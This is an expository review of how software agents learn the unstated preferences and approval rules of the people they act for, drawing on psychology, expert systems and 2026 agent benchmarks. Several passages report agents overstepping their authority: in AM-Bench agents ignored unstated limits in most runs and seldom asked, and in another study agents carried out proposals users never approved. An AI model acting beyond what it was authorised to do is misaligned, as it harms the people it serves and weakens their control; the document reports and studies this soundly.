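# How automated agents learn the unstated decision rules of the people they act for

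## What an unstated decision rule is and why an agent needs a model of it

An automated agent is a software system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by booking a trip, sorting mail or changing code. Delegation means letting such an agent make or carry out decisions that the person would otherwise make. The instructions people give are nearly always shorter than the rules they would have followed if they had decided alone. The agent has to fill the gap by using a default, asking a question or consulting a model of the person built from earlier evidence. Attempts to build such models range from interviews with physicians in the 1970s to the language-model agents of 2026.

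*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a simple example. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused on sight but never ruled out. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when one party acts for another whose interests differ. Here the agent has no stake in the layover, so their interests do not differ, and the loss comes entirely from what the traveller left out of the instruction.

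### The terms, applied to the flight

The traveller has a regular way of choosing flights that weighs price against waiting time and perhaps other things. This is a tacit decision rule, the regular way a person decides a kind of case without having put the rule into words, and perhaps without being able to. Elicitation is any procedure for getting information about that rule from the person, such as asking them to fill in a form or rank three itineraries. To interpret the answers, an agent needs a human model, which is the set of assumptions it makes about how a person's wishes produce their words and choices. Even an agent that takes "cheapest" literally has one, because it assumes that people mention everything they care about. Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and the way the person really decides.

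Suppose a traveller can choose between a $1,100 itinerary with a 3-hour layover and a $980 itinerary with a 27-hour layover, and counts each hour of waiting as a $20 expense. The full costs are then $1,160 and $1,520, so the first ticket is clearly better. An agent whose model of the traveller leaves out the cost of waiting would buy the second because its fare is lower.

The model need not be exact, though. The long layover saves $120 but adds 24 hours, so the agent will choose the right ticket as long as it assumes the traveller values an hour of waiting at more than $5. It could wrongly assume $8 or $50 and still choose the right flight.

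Errors in the form of the rule are harder to spot. Suppose instead that the traveller will never accept more than ten hours, at any price. An agent that values time at $15 an hour picks correctly between the two itineraries above, and may do so for years. Then a sale brings the 27-hour itinerary down to $700. With travel time included, the agent calculates a total of $1,105, against $1,145 for the shorter itinerary, and buys the longer one. Its earlier purchases gave no sign of the error because they all fit the traveller's rule.

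### Goals, choices and permissions

The agent may not know the traveller's goal, which is to be in Washington before a certain meeting. It may not know the traveller's rule for choosing among itineraries that all meet that goal. Or it may not know the rule for whether it can search, hold a fare or pay without asking. The agent can know one of these without knowing the others, and each gap causes different problems.

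*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) created gaps of this kind by blurring or removing the goal, the background information or the limits on permitted actions in 48 computer tasks. It tested five language models, each inside four different harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in all. With full instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the limits in 98.7%. With the goal missing, completion fell to 13.8%. With the limits missing, the agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but compliance with the limits fell to 4.7%.

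A missing goal therefore tends to stop the work, and somebody notices, whereas work with a missing limit can finish and appear successful. Huang and colleagues scored the agents against limits nobody had told them, in environments stocked with restricted tools, so the 4.7% compliance rate is not an estimate of how agents behave in daily use. But the agents also seldom asked questions. The researchers estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

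*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an agent with a good picture of what someone wants cannot work out from it what the agent may do, because "a preference does not imply authorization". In the paper's example, an assistant proposes to decline cold sales pitches from now on without consulting the user, who either accepts or moves on to something else. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant is entitled to turn it down only if the user accepted the proposal, though the user may dislike sales pitches equally in either case.

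The researchers built 160 scenarios around such matched histories and gave credit for a pair only when the agent acted in the accepted case and asked in the ignored one. No combination of the four models and six memory set-ups they tested got more than 23% of pairs right. All four models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better. More worryingly, when Chen and colleagues added the assistant's old proposals to what one agent could see, without noting whether the user had agreed, the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%. This is overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the person's request authorised.

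Here the agent needs an approval rule, which determines whether it may take a proposed action, must ask first, or may not take it. A standing rule is an approval rule written in advance for a whole class of actions. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give an example for an employee whose meeting has moved. The agent may rebook on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits it can hold a fare and draft a notice. It asks when the increase is near the cap, and an international itinerary needs approval. Armesto and Kolb call the permitted region a "delegation envelope" and suggest that more serious actions should require more confidence that they fall inside it. Their proposal is conceptual and has no experiment to support it, but it shows how much even a modest standing rule has to contain.

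### Why people leave the rule unsaid

The best-known reason that decision rules go unstated comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. The same holds for recognising a face or diagnosing a disease at the bedside. Telling the rider the rule does not help much either. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) gave a correct formula that no beginner can use, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.

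The lecture also describes a 1949 experiment that bears more directly on delegation. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but they could not say which syllables those were, though the experimenters could. An observer can thus identify a regularity in someone's behaviour that the person cannot report.

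How far this goes depends on what "tacit" means. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, finds two readings in Polanyi. On the weak reading, people can follow a rule without having it in words, while on the strong reading nobody could ever put it into words. Against the strong reading, the paper cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that there must be an answer to "how does one do it?", even if the person doing it doesn't know the answer. The weak reading is enough for an agent, since a rule that exists may show in behaviour. However, the paper cautions that similar outputs can have very different causes. For example, the agent's $15-an-hour rule matched the traveller's choices, but the traveller was following a different rule.

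Much of what travellers leave out is not tacit in Polanyi's sense, because they could easily state a rule such as "no layover over ten hours" if asked. It is harder for them to say how much money would make up for a night at the airport. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the sociologist Harry Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but leave unstated for reasons particular to their society.

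Often people leave a rule unstated because writing it down takes effort. Huang and colleagues note that users may lack the time or domain knowledge to specify a task fully. According to *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal-assistant agents, users usually open with a short request and refine it in response to drafts and questions. Each task in the test therefore has a set of "hidden intents", which are requirements that the opening request omits and the agent has to infer or ask about.

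Nobody can list every case in advance, either, and the right answer depends on the circumstances. On the flight, a day in a stopover city might be welcome on a holiday but unacceptable before a meeting. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) collected everyday requests that have similar unstated limits. "Delete old documents to free up space" is not meant to include active projects or files without a backup, and "Turn on Do Not Disturb" may need an exception for emergency contacts. Of the 16 models they tested early in 2026, the best met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That rate is low partly because they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

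Sometimes a person has no finished rule to state. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) separates preferences that people can spell out beforehand, such as "under $500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm", from preferences they construct while looking at the options, such as which dress feels right for a friend's wedding. The paper counts finding the cheapest nonstop flight for a recurring business trip among the easily delegated tasks. That task is easy largely because "nonstop" is specified, and the traveller from Melbourne did not specify it.

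### The same obstacle in expert systems

Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, typically with if-then rules. The rules had to come from specialists, but the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote that much of an expert's knowledge is private because the expert is "unable" to share it, even if willing. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he called getting such knowledge into programs "the bottleneck problem", and the difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

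His group got around this by working through cases instead of asking for general principles. For PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests, engineers went through 100 chosen cases with one physiologist and drew out 55 rules, which no textbook contained. They then ran the rules on further cases and showed him the results. He was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules agreed so far, and each failure led to a repair. On 150 new cases, the program then agreed with him between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be to count as agreement. The interviews took less than 50 hours.

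So the bottleneck could be overcome, at least for one narrow task and one patient expert. Progress was slower with MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on that project, describes a loop in which the specialist proposed a rule, an engineer entered it, and both then tested it on old and new cases until no more problems appeared. Contrary to the team's assumption, some specialists could not write each rule without looking at the rest. To judge how strongly a piece of evidence counted, they had to compare it with the evidence in similar rules, so asking them for a rule in isolation produced a worse one.

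Nobody will spend 50 hours explaining their taste in flights. An agent has to make do with less.

### What an agent can learn from

The easiest evidence to get is the traveller's stated preference, which is what they say they want in an instruction, a rating or an answer. Ellis and Huang point out that a statement can in principle be as precise as anyone likes, while a handful of choices never fully determines a preference. In practice, a statement's precision depends on the writer, and there is separate evidence on how well people can report the way they choose.

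An agent can also learn from past bookings. A revealed preference is what a person's choices show they want, given assumptions about how they choose. If the traveller took a $1,900 nonstop flight last year, an agent may conclude that they will pay a lot to save time, but an employer may have paid for the ticket. Preference learning means fitting a model of what a person wants to their choices, comparisons, corrections or answers, and the result always depends on assumptions about how the person chooses and responds.

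The agent can also ask the traveller. "Would you take a 27-hour layover to save $120?" would have prevented the mishap with one interruption, but only an agent that already suspects layovers matter will ask it. Finally, the agent can learn from approvals. When the traveller lets it hold a fare, that is good evidence that they accept this hold, weaker evidence that they would accept the next one, and close to no evidence that they would let the agent pay.

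### Two ways to score a delegated decision

Agreement is the share of decisions in which the agent did what the person would have done. Ellis and Huang call their measure of it the "match rate", and the PUFF test also measured agreement. Outcome quality is how good the result was by some standard. MYCIN's builders came closer to measuring this when they asked a panel of experts to judge its advice. In 90% of cases, a majority judged the program's decisions to be the same as, or as good as, their own.

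The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, two agents might each make ten bookings for the traveller who counts an hour's wait as $20. Nine times, Agent A picks the flight the traveller would have chosen, but on the tenth it books the one with the 27-hour layover, a loss of $360. Agent B picks the traveller's choice six times and overpays by $20 for an otherwise identical flight the other four times, a loss of $80.

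| | Agreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | $360 |
| Agent B | 60% | $80 |

Agreement counts every miss equally, whether trivial or serious. It also rewards an agent for copying mistakes. If the traveller would have overlooked an identical seat at $100 less, an agent that overlooks it too scores a match. Ellis and Huang's experiment used choices between lotteries, including some pairs where one lottery was better on any sensible view, and an agent that copies a mistaken choice in those pairs counts as successful.

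Outcome quality is hard to judge because the agent first has to find the right standard. In diagnosis, the standard is independent of the person the agent acts for, since a patient either has a lung disease or doesn't, whatever the physiologist thinks. In other tasks, the standard depends on the person. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that an agent can check a battery's voltage but not whether a novel will move the reader. Similarly, the figure of $20 an hour came from the traveller, and an agent that has it wrong will also misjudge how well it did.

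Permissions need to be scored separately. If only the choice of ticket is scored, an agent that buys exactly the ticket the traveller would have bought does perfectly on both measures, even if it had no authority to pay. Armesto and Kolb count acting without authority as a separate failure from giving a wrong answer. For approval rules, then, evaluators should compare whether the agent acted, asked or held back with what the person would have wanted it to do.

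## Can people report how they choose?

Asking people for their decision rules works only if they know how they choose, and according to an influential line of psychological research since the 1970s, they mostly don't.

### The stockings on the right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known statement of this view. In one of their experiments, interviewers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

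Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by looking back at how they made it. For example, the knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for choosing it than its place on a table. Such an explanation is right only when the plausible reason happens to be the real one, and in that case an outsider should be able to explain the choice equally well.

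Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read the file of a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, both groups' answers matched the true effects almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). But when the ratings were of how much they liked her, the readers' answers had a correlation of −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

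Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own guesses about what would matter, however, turned out no better than their subjects' reports. They also granted that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that the stocking case tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding.

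The stocking study should also be read cautiously when the question is delegation, because shoppers would not want an agent to copy their bias towards the right-hand end of the table. An agent told only about knit and sheerness would miss a real influence on the shopper's choices but serve the shopper just as well. It needs to know how much the shopper cares about sheerness compared with, say, price, and the study could not measure that because the four pairs were identical.

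### One hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), studied people's knowledge of how they choose. They ran three studies with 300 Americans in each and analyzed data from between 235 and 251 of them per study. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, described in a table by nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, rated on attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

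Afterwards the participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done.

To check these reports, the researchers fitted models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, the person gives each attribute a weight w between −1 and 1, and each home has a score x between 0 and 1 on each attribute. The value of a home is the weighted sum

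value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and the person usually, though not always, chooses the home with the higher value. Psychologists have long fitted sums like this to people's judgments. But Morris and colleagues point out that earlier tests of self-knowledge assumed everyone used the full sum, so that a person who took a shortcut and said so could look mistaken. In their own data, the full sum was the best description of only 40% of participants.

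One shortcut is to choose based on a single attribute. Another is to give equal weight to every attribute one cares about. The third is to note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.3 and 0.7.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
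|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sum | 0.415 | 0.365 | A |
| Size alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Both attributes count equally | 0.7 | 1.0 | B |
| Only which home is better on each | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

People can combine some of these shortcuts, which makes six possible methods in all. The researchers found the method and weights that best explained each person's choices, with a penalty for more flexible methods. When tested on simulated choosers with known rules, this procedure identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

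Participants reported their weights well. The correlation between a person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. Participants were less accurate about their decision method. The share who reported the right one of six methods was 35% and 36% in the home studies and 47% in the film study, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. These errors may matter less to an agent than they seem to, because different methods often lead to the same choice, as three of the four in the table do.

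Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average guess for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest guess was 0.80, made by only three of them, and the senior faculty were the furthest off.

### People who used a single attribute

About half of the participants in the home studies chose on one attribute alone, so they had only one thing to report. Their correlation is 1 if they name the right attribute and about −0.13 if they name a wrong one, because the two lists of nine weights then have their only non-zero entries in different places. Someone who traded off five attributes had a much harder question to answer. The average correlation of 0.80 includes both kinds of participant.

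Without the single-attribute users, the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so most of the accuracy remains. The gap between homes and films also stays about the same, so the small share of single-attribute users in the film sample (15%) doesn't explain it. Films were harder to report on for some other reason, perhaps because plot and dialogue are harder to tell apart than size and traffic.

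A high correlation can also come from people knowing which attributes they ignored. A renter who correctly gives zero weight to six attributes raises the correlation, but an agent choosing between two decent homes needs to know how the renter trades off the other three. When the researchers looked only at the three attributes each person weighted most heavily, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The film figure suggests that a questionnaire alone is a poor basis for letting an agent choose someone's films.

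The accuracy of people's reports ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither attention, reasoning ability, experience with such choices nor people's ratings of their own self-insight reliably predicted who would be accurate. An agent therefore can't decide how far to trust a user's report by asking the user how well they understand their own choices.

The fitted weights are only an approximation. None of the six methods includes a firm limit, such as the traveller's ten-hour cap on layovers, so if a participant followed such a rule and reported it faithfully, the comparison could still count some of the report as error. Morris and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as lower bounds for this kind of reason, though their checks suggested that the models' assumptions were not badly wrong.

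### What an onlooker could tell

Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that outsiders would report how people choose as well as the people themselves. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants with earlier ones. Each observer saw all 100 of the other person's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then reported the weights and method they thought the person had used. Observers earned more money the more accurate they were, while the original participants had no such incentive.

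The observers still did worse. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. They were also less likely to identify the right method. So people had some information about their own choices that a careful observer lacked. The obvious source is introspection, but people might also have drawn on memories of earlier choices or on beliefs about what sort of person they are. The researchers think such memories and beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

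Unlike a human onlooker, an agent can fit a model to a user's choices, which is how the researchers got the weights against which they scored everyone. An agent with 100 well-designed choices from a user would need the user's own report much less. But simulations showed that the researchers needed about that many choices to measure one person's weights and method accurately, and few people will make 100 practice choices for a travel assistant. Rating nine attributes is far less work, and for most people in the home studies, it would have given the agent a fairly accurate picture of what mattered to them.

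### Describing a rule to a stranger

Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, had people explain their choices to a stranger, who then tried to reproduce the choices. This came closer to measuring how many decisions an agent would get right, which a correlation between weights does not measure.

In the first experiment, about 1,500 people each made 25 choices between two lotteries. At an unannounced point, the experimenters asked them to write a message describing how they had made their last five decisions. A second person read the message and guessed the five choices, and both could earn $5 if a guess was right. The second person saw the decisions in a new order with new labels, so writers had to describe a way of choosing, because a message like "I took the first one" would not help.

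Some choices are so obvious that anyone could guess them without help. Arrieta and Nielsen therefore had other strangers guess without seeing the message, and measured how describable a way of choosing was by the difference:

message gain = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

The researchers focused on choices about which people disagreed. In the lottery experiment, strangers who received no message guessed these choices correctly between 53% and 56% of the time, little better than chance. A second experiment used charities instead of lotteries, with a real $1,000 donation at stake. Some people chose from menus of two charities and others from menus of six, but strangers always guessed between two so that the larger menus did not make guessing harder.

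| What people chose between | Message gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lotteries with two possible outcomes | 2.5 |
| Lotteries with three possible outcomes | 4.6 |
| Lotteries with ten possible outcomes | 12.0 |
| Two charities | 9.3 |
| Six charities | 14.7 |

The messages helped most when the original choice was most complicated. Arrieta and Nielsen's explanation is that people handle harder choices by following a procedure, which is easier to put into words than a feeling. With two outcomes, a person can look at both lotteries and go with a feeling. Ten outcomes are too many to take in, so people follow steps, such as comparing the average payments first and looking at the worst outcome only if the averages are close.

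Other answers fit this account. The share of people who said they had developed a shortcut rose from 18% with two outcomes to 37% with ten, and people did not find the ten-outcome lotteries any harder to choose between. The experiment can't show whether they switched from feeling to a rule or from an intricate rule to a simpler one. Repetition probably helped too, because everyone knew they would face 25 choices of the same kind. In the charity experiment, there was no difference between small and large menus among people who had to write their message before the tenth round.

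By this reasoning, a traveller who compares dozens of fares every month is more likely to have a rule they can write down than one who occasionally picks between two flights. That rule may still be a bad one. When lotteries had ten possible outcomes, 48% of people at least once picked a lottery that was worse than the alternative on any sensible view, compared with 19% when lotteries had two. People for whom a stranger reproduced all five choices made this mistake less often than others, but that does not show that having a procedure prevented it.

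Even with a message, strangers guessed only about 65% of the contested ten-outcome choices correctly. Some errors may have occurred because the strangers misread a good description or applied it carelessly. In a follow-up registered in June 2025, *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen planned to give the descriptions to 2,000 new people and test whether they applied the descriptions less consistently to complicated lotteries. Software should make fewer mistakes in reading and applying descriptions. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 guess instead of strangers, the messages again helped most with the ten-outcome lotteries.

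Arrieta and Nielsen see no direct conflict between their results and the stocking experiment. Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had chosen something and checked whether the answers mentioned a subtle influence they had planted. Arrieta and Nielsen asked people how they had chosen, and counted an answer as good if someone else could use it. An agent's question is much closer to how people choose than to why.

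### A list and a blank box

Participants in all these experiments had a lot of help. Morris and colleagues gave people nine attributes to rate, after showing them the same nine in a table 100 times. The people who wrote messages about charities could consult a list of attributes as they wrote. Someone who types a free-form instruction to an agent has no such list. Morris and colleagues also asked participants to describe their choices in their own words before rating anything, but did not analyse these answers.

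Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can list their own objectives. They gave MBA students a page with 19 blank lines and asked them to write down every objective relevant to choosing an MBA programme, a decision the students had recently made for themselves. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

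The 62 students who completed the task correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked an average of 13.6 on the master list, and more than half of those matched nothing they had written. Some of the additions were important to the students, since 71% had failed to write down at least one of the objectives they later ranked in their top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Other additions may have been trivial, because ticking a box takes little effort and a list can suggest concerns that a person never had.

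The traveller's instruction to buy the cheapest flight looks like the same failure. The traveller would probably have filled in a line for layovers if a form had included one. An agent can also draw out more objectives without a complete form. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), the same three researchers found that people produced more objectives when they saw the names of general categories, or when the experimenters told them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less. A travel agent program could use both of the better methods by asking whether the user has anything to add about timing, comfort or changes of plan.

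The correlation of 0.80 therefore describes what people can report once someone else has worked out what to ask them. A designer can draw up a reasonable list of questions in advance for homes and flights, but an open-ended assistant that may have to book a plumber and then choose a present has to produce the list itself.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Every method described so far assumes that the person has a rule, whether or not they can report it. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic thinks the research fits this account better than the view that people report preferences they already have.

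The main evidence comes from an experiment that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the long shot.

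The same people ranked the same two bets in opposite orders, depending on whether they were asked to price the bets or choose between them. Slovic attributes this reversal to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the amounts that can be won, whereas choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. When a later experiment used prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to price, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. Most people preferred $1,600 in a year and a half to $2,500 in five years, yet most put a higher cash price on the later payment.

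Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals because their theory of choice requires a stable ranking. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments and designed their own experiments to avoid them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency, but few users will choose a flight or a film under those conditions.

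An agent that asks "How much would you pay to avoid a 27-hour layover?" may thus get an answer that conflicts with what the traveller would pick from two itineraries on a screen. Neither answer is necessarily a misreport of a truer preference. The agent may do best to present the choice in the form in which the person would otherwise have made it, which for flights usually means showing a few real options. The risk of conflicting answers is greatest when the options are close in value, as the casino bets were. Rewording the question is unlikely to make a traveller want a flight that is both slower and more expensive.

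Morris and colleagues' participants could hardly have reported their preferences so well if they had invented them afresh for each choice. They could, however, have formed a rule during the first few choices and then kept to it, so the results do not necessarily count against Slovic. The reports came after 100 choices and concerned only those choices. Morris and colleagues note that people might use different weights for real homes, and that they did not test whether people can say how they will choose in future. An instruction to an agent concerns a future choice, and often comes from someone who has not yet looked at any options. The traveller from Melbourne may have left out the layover because they had not yet formed a view about it.

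## Clinical psychologists and the formulas fitted to their judgments

An observer can fit a formula to a large number of people's decisions instead of asking them how they decide. Morris and colleagues did this to check what people reported about their own choices. Psychologists had begun using the method on experts decades earlier and found that the formula was often more accurate than the expert it copied.

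The classic demonstration is Goldberg's (1970) *Man Versus Model of Man*. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, considered a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The centre rarely learns what happened afterwards, so nobody can calculate which warning signs matter most. But the psychologist is probably inconsistent, and may judge the same facts differently when tired. A formula that always weighed the facts the way the psychologist usually does should predict better than the psychologist, and nobody would need to know what happened to the callers to build it.

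Goldberg tested the idea on ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, meaning a loss of contact with reality, or neurosis, an older term for emotional disturbance without that loss, so the ratings could be checked against known answers. The psychologists saw only a profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered. If they were right, simply adding up the scores should work badly.

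### From ratings to a formula

The method is called policy capturing. The analyst describes every case with the same set of numbers, here the 11 scores, and the person judges many cases from those numbers. The analyst then uses linear regression to fit a weighted sum like the one in the study of homes and films, with the weights that minimize the total squared error between the sum and the person's ratings. These weights are the person's captured policy, and the formula can rate any new profile without the person.

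Fitting the formula doesn't involve the true diagnoses, so if a psychologist gives too much weight to the paranoia scale, the formula does too. But the formula always gives identical profiles the same rating, whereas the psychologist might rate the same profile 4 on Monday and 7 on Friday.

Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then scored both the psychologist and the formula against them. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' ratings averaged 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases and only very slightly less accurate in the other four.

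### When the copy is more accurate than the person

The lens model equation explains this result. It comes from dividing both the ratings and the diagnoses into two parts. A psychologist's ratings consist of what the fitted formula predicts plus a remainder that it misses. The diagnoses consist of what the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores predicts, plus a remainder of their own. Regression always leaves a remainder that has no correlation with any weighted sum of the same scores. The ratings can therefore match the diagnoses in only two ways, either because the two formulas agree or because the two remainders do. Adding these together gives

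rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's data |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | Correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the psychologist's formula and the best formula | 0.68 |
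| C | Correlation between the two remainders | 0.08 |

The square roots are there because a formula that has a correlation of R with something leaves a remainder of relative size √(1 − R²).

Now suppose the formula replaces the psychologist. Its ratings follow the formula perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, and the second term vanishes because there is no remainder. The accuracy of the formula, rₘ, is then just

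rₘ = G·Rₑ

Subtracting the psychologist's accuracy from the formula's gives

rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

so the formula is more accurate than the person whenever

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

With the averages in the table, the formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The left side of the condition is 0.31 × 0.23 = 0.07, and the right side is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The difference, between 0.02 and 0.03, is the formula's lead, apart from rounding.

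The left side is what the formula gains by dropping the psychologist's inconsistency, and the right side is what it loses by dropping good judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as correctly noticing that a high score on one scale is a bad sign only when another score is low. In these data, C would have had to be about 0.13 to cancel the gain. Researchers seldom find values that high. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of 0.08 from earlier research, the same as Goldberg's.

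Researchers often call Rₛ "consistency", which is slightly misleading because someone who consistently applied a rule more complex than a weighted sum would also have an Rₛ below 1. The formula would still be more accurate than this person if the complex part of the rule had little to do with the diagnosis.

The gain is also small compared with the error the formula leaves uncorrected. The best weighted sum reached 0.46, so the psychologists' mistaken weights lowered their accuracy by about 0.15, while their departures from their own formulas lowered it by only about 0.03. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if people share a misconception about some piece of information, formulas fitted to their judgments will contain it too.

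### New cases and pooled judgments

A regression can fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Goldberg therefore also built each formula from some of the profiles and compared it with the psychologist on the rest. Formulas built from half the profiles still did better in 86% of the comparisons. Those built from 123 profiles did better in 79%, and those built from 86 profiles in 72%.

The results varied across hospitals. In the largest group of patients, all 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied, but in another group the average psychologist's judgments correlated 0.20 with the diagnoses and the average formula's only 0.13. An agent that replaces a person with a formula because the formula is more accurate overall could therefore do worse than the person on some kinds of cases.

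The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient, however, was more accurate than the formula fitted to it. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the formula 0.33. The lens model equation shows why. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual inconsistency, which raised Rₛ to 0.89 and left less for the formula to improve. C was also higher, at 0.13, and with these numbers any C above about 0.09 favours people over their formula. Because the pooled judgment requires 29 people to look at every case, Goldberg suggested using its formula when their time is scarce. The formula's correlation of 0.33 was still better than that of the typical psychologist or the typical individual formula.

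Machine-learning researchers have found a similar effect in models that imitate many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in its data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who each knew some of a set of invented facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts, each right about 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it did about as well as a single expert. Always choosing the most probable answer cancels out the experts' independent errors, but not the errors they share.

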